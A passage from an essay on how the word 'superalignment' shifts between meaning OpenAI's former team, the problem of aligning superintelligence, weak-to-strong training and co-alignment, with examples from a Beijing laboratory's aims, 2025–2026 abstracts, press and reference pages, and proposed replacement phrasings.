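The meaning may change between the two premises, depending on what the Beijing laboratory wants. The laboratory first appeared in public in March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, where the city announced it as one of a group of seven laboratories for AI safety and governance. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. It has more than 50 researchers, in fields that include brain science, psychology and ethics. Its founding director is Zeng Yi, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI.

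Most of the laboratory's stated aims fit the problem sense. It wants "effective oversight, guidance, and risk control" for superintelligence and for the most advanced current models, and it wants to test its work on current models. OpenAI's team could have agreed to nearly all of this. But the laboratory also wants to guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity," which is closer to Zeng's idea of a symbiotic society. It plans to combine alignment through external supervision with alignment through internal mechanisms, which resemble the two halves of the framework in his 2025 paper.

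However, the demand that humans change their values comes from the paper by Zeng and colleagues. It appears in neither the profile nor *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, Beijing Normal University's notice of the launch. A journalist who attributed it to the laboratory would be assuming that an institution holds every view its director has published. The laboratory's aims are also loosely worded. One objective in the launch notice is an AI safety framework "for superalignment," while the corresponding objective in the profile is an approach to superalignment "that ensures AI safety and controllability." The framework serves superalignment in the notice, whereas superalignment makes AI safe in the profile, though the difference may only be due to translation.

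The argument works only if both institutions accept the same outcome as success. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend, while people keep the values they already have. OpenAI's team would have reached its goal, but Zeng and colleagues would consider the work half done. Either judgment fits the laboratory's published aims, because the engineers would clearly have achieved effective oversight, but "harmonious coexistence" might require more.

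Officials who want American and Chinese researchers to cooperate don't have to settle this first. Two laboratories could exchange methods for detecting deceptive models even if they disagreed about whether humans should change, because both need to know when a model is lying. An agreement to "advance superalignment" would be riskier. One side might spend its share of the money on supervising AI and the other on preparing the public to live with it, and each could then accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

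The opposite mistake is also possible, because institutions can use different words for the same goal. An official who sorted research groups by whether they used "superalignment" might put the Beijing laboratory with OpenAI's team and leave out Sequent, as well as Anthropic, which has called the problem "scalable oversight."

### Five abstracts and some later papers

Abstracts are a good place to look for changes of meaning because they are short and many readers read nothing else. The five in the table all date from 2025 and contain the word "superalignment". They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each sense is. The oldest is from the first version of *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, a position paper by Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025).

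| Abstract | What "superalignment" refers to | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How to align superintelligence with human values so that it benefits society | Problem |
| Zeng and colleagues | Keeping much smarter systems aligned with people, and later one half or the other of the proposed solution | Problem, then co-alignment |
| *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* | The limit that human-made data may put on a model's capability | Problem, but a different one |
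| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Something that a weak-to-strong method "can help" | Problem or method |
| Dong and colleagues | Something that uses weak-to-strong training and has a "stage" | Method |

None of the five uses the word for OpenAI's team. Only Kim and colleagues use it purely for the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

The entry for *Limitations of refinement methods* shows that even "the superalignment problem" can refer to different things. The abstract begins with the concern that models aligned using human-produced data may never get beyond the human level. The concern is that aligned models will not be capable enough, whereas OpenAI worried that very capable models will not be aligned. Dong and colleagues also start from the concern that a shortage of reliable human labels will limit performance. A company with no interest in safety would pay to solve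 that problem, and solving it could make OpenAI's problem more urgent by producing superhuman models sooner.

Under assumptions common in this area, *Limitations of refinement methods* shows that training on weak labels leaves an error that can't be removed, even if the labels are refined first. Both methods fall short of an ideal procedure that may be impossible to compute. The paper doesn't claim to solve the superalignment problem, and a reader who took that term in OpenAI's sense could easily mistake the result for a proof about controlling superintelligence.

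Publications from 2026 also differ in how they use the word. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "superalignment" for the goal of keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and names scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as two approaches to it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, put "Superalignment" in a chart beside RLHF and other training methods. They list the same two approaches under it, so the word there refers to a family of techniques.

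*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes superalignment research as the search for scalable ways to evaluate models more capable than their overseers, and to make the models' behavior understandable to people. This is narrower than aligning them. An evaluation that correctly shows that a model is disposed to deceive its users would count as a success under this description, even though the model is badly misaligned and someone still has to fix it.

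Titles can also mislead. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to break a task into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. The paper contrasts this approach with training a strong model on a weak one's labels, which is what a reader who knows the word "superalignment" from weak-to-strong papers might expect from the title.

### What readers learn from the press and reference pages

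Singh wrote the Business Standard explainer after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." She uses the problem sense throughout, describing superalignment as the challenge of keeping control over AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. She clearly explains why this is difficult and doesn't mention OpenAI's former team, so readers are unlikely to confuse the problem with the team.

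But none of the researchers Singh quotes uses the word. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence," which means the same thing. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Singh quotes this to explain why nobody has solved the superalignment problem. It is relevant, but Pachocki was also warning about how fast companies can safely go now, with systems that are not yet superintelligent. A reader who thinks superalignment is a concern for the distant future could miss the urgency of his warning.

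A reader who looks up "superalignment" will find conflicting answers. IBM's reference page and a page from AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI safety, are both titled "What is superalignment?" On IBM's page, Jonker and McGrath define the word in terms of superintelligence and mention OpenAI's team much later. The AISafety.info page begins with the team, "a division within OpenAI," and then describes its strategy, including a plan to test its solutions in public so that other labs would adopt them. Someone who read only IBM's page would probably think superalignment still exists, while someone who read only the AISafety.info page would probably think it ended in May 2024.

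Jonker and McGrath also say that one of their "superalignment techniques," automated alignment research, uses "already aligned superhuman AI systems." Anyone who had such systems would already have solved a large part of the problem the technique is meant to solve. OpenAI instead planned to start with a roughly human-level system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Jonker and McGrath quote on the same technique, presents aligned superhuman systems as a condition, starting his sentence with "If we manage to align somewhat-superhuman systems."

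A single sentence can distinguish the senses. The glossary of Ultralytics, a company that makes computer-vision software, defines superalignment as the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than their supervisors "and the name of the research program OpenAI launched in 2023." The page has no special authority, but a reader who starts there will understand both a news story about the team and an article about the problem.

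### The case for keeping the word

People routinely handle words with several related meanings. They understand, for example, that "Parliament burned down in 1834" refers to the building. The senses of "superalignment" are connected in a similar way. OpenAI named its team after the problem, the team developed the training method to study the problem, and Zeng and colleagues offer mutual adjustment as a better answer to it. Knowing one sense therefore helps a reader understand the others.

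Readers can also often tell from context which sense is meant, since only a team can hire people and only a training method can have a stage. In writing, a capital letter helps too. Most researchers would see at once what was wrong with the three arguments above. The risk of confusion is greater with phrases like "progress on superalignment" or "a commitment to superalignment," which make sense in more than one way and tend to appear in press releases and funding applications.

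The best argument for the word is that it may attract people to a neglected problem. OpenAI put it at the top of a public call for machine learning researchers in 2023, then used it for a $10 million grants program. Since then a laboratory in Beijing has included the word in its name, and Singh has explained it to newspaper readers. "Aligning AI systems much smarter than humans" is clearer but would be a poor name for a fellowship. If a short, slightly vague word led even a few good researchers to work on the problem, it might have done more good than harm.

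It is hard to tell whether the name helped attract applicants. OpenAI also offered money and well-known leaders and promised a large amount of computing power, any of which could have attracted them. Sequent's founders came together under a name that doesn't contain the word "superalignment".

The evidence of harm is also weak. No study seems to have measured how often people draw false conclusions from the word, or examined whether any funder or official has made a worse decision because of it. The cases above show writers changing senses or leaving out a premise, but they don't show that readers believed anything false as a result.

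Researchers could test whether the word "superalignment" misleads readers by giving 400 people the same short news story about a weak-to-strong result, with "superalignment" in half of the copies and "weak-to-strong training" in the rest. They could then ask everyone whether the result brings people closer to controlling a superintelligence. If both groups gave similar answers, there would be less reason to worry about the word in stories of this kind. A large difference would show that the choice of word can mislead people even when the rest of the story is the same.

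### What to write instead

Writers don't have to wait for such an experiment, because a more exact phrase costs them only a few words.

| Sense | Replacement | What to add where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Team | OpenAI's former Superalignment team | The dates, July 2023 to May 2024 |
| Problem | Aligning AI systems much smarter than humans | Whose intent or values the systems should follow |
| Method | Weak-to-strong training | The models, the task and the score |
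| Co-alignment | Mutual adjustment of human and AI values | What humans would have to change |

The additions are useful because the replacements can still be vague. "Aligning AI systems much smarter than humans" leaves open whether a system should obey its owner or refuse to help him seize power. "Weak-to-strong training improved" could refer to picking better chatbot answers or to classifying pictures of trucks.

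The following invented sentence contains all three equivocations:

> OpenAI abandoned superalignment in 2024, but researchers have made rapid progress on it since, and China now has a laboratory pursuing the same goal.

With the replacements, it might become:

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. Researchers have since achieved much higher scores in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, but nobody knows whether the new methods would work on a superintelligence. A laboratory in Beijing studies how to oversee superintelligence and guide it towards harmonious coexistence with people.

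The new version is more than twice as long and omits the claim that the laboratory has the same goal as OpenAI's team. A writer who wanted to keep that claim would have to specify the goal.
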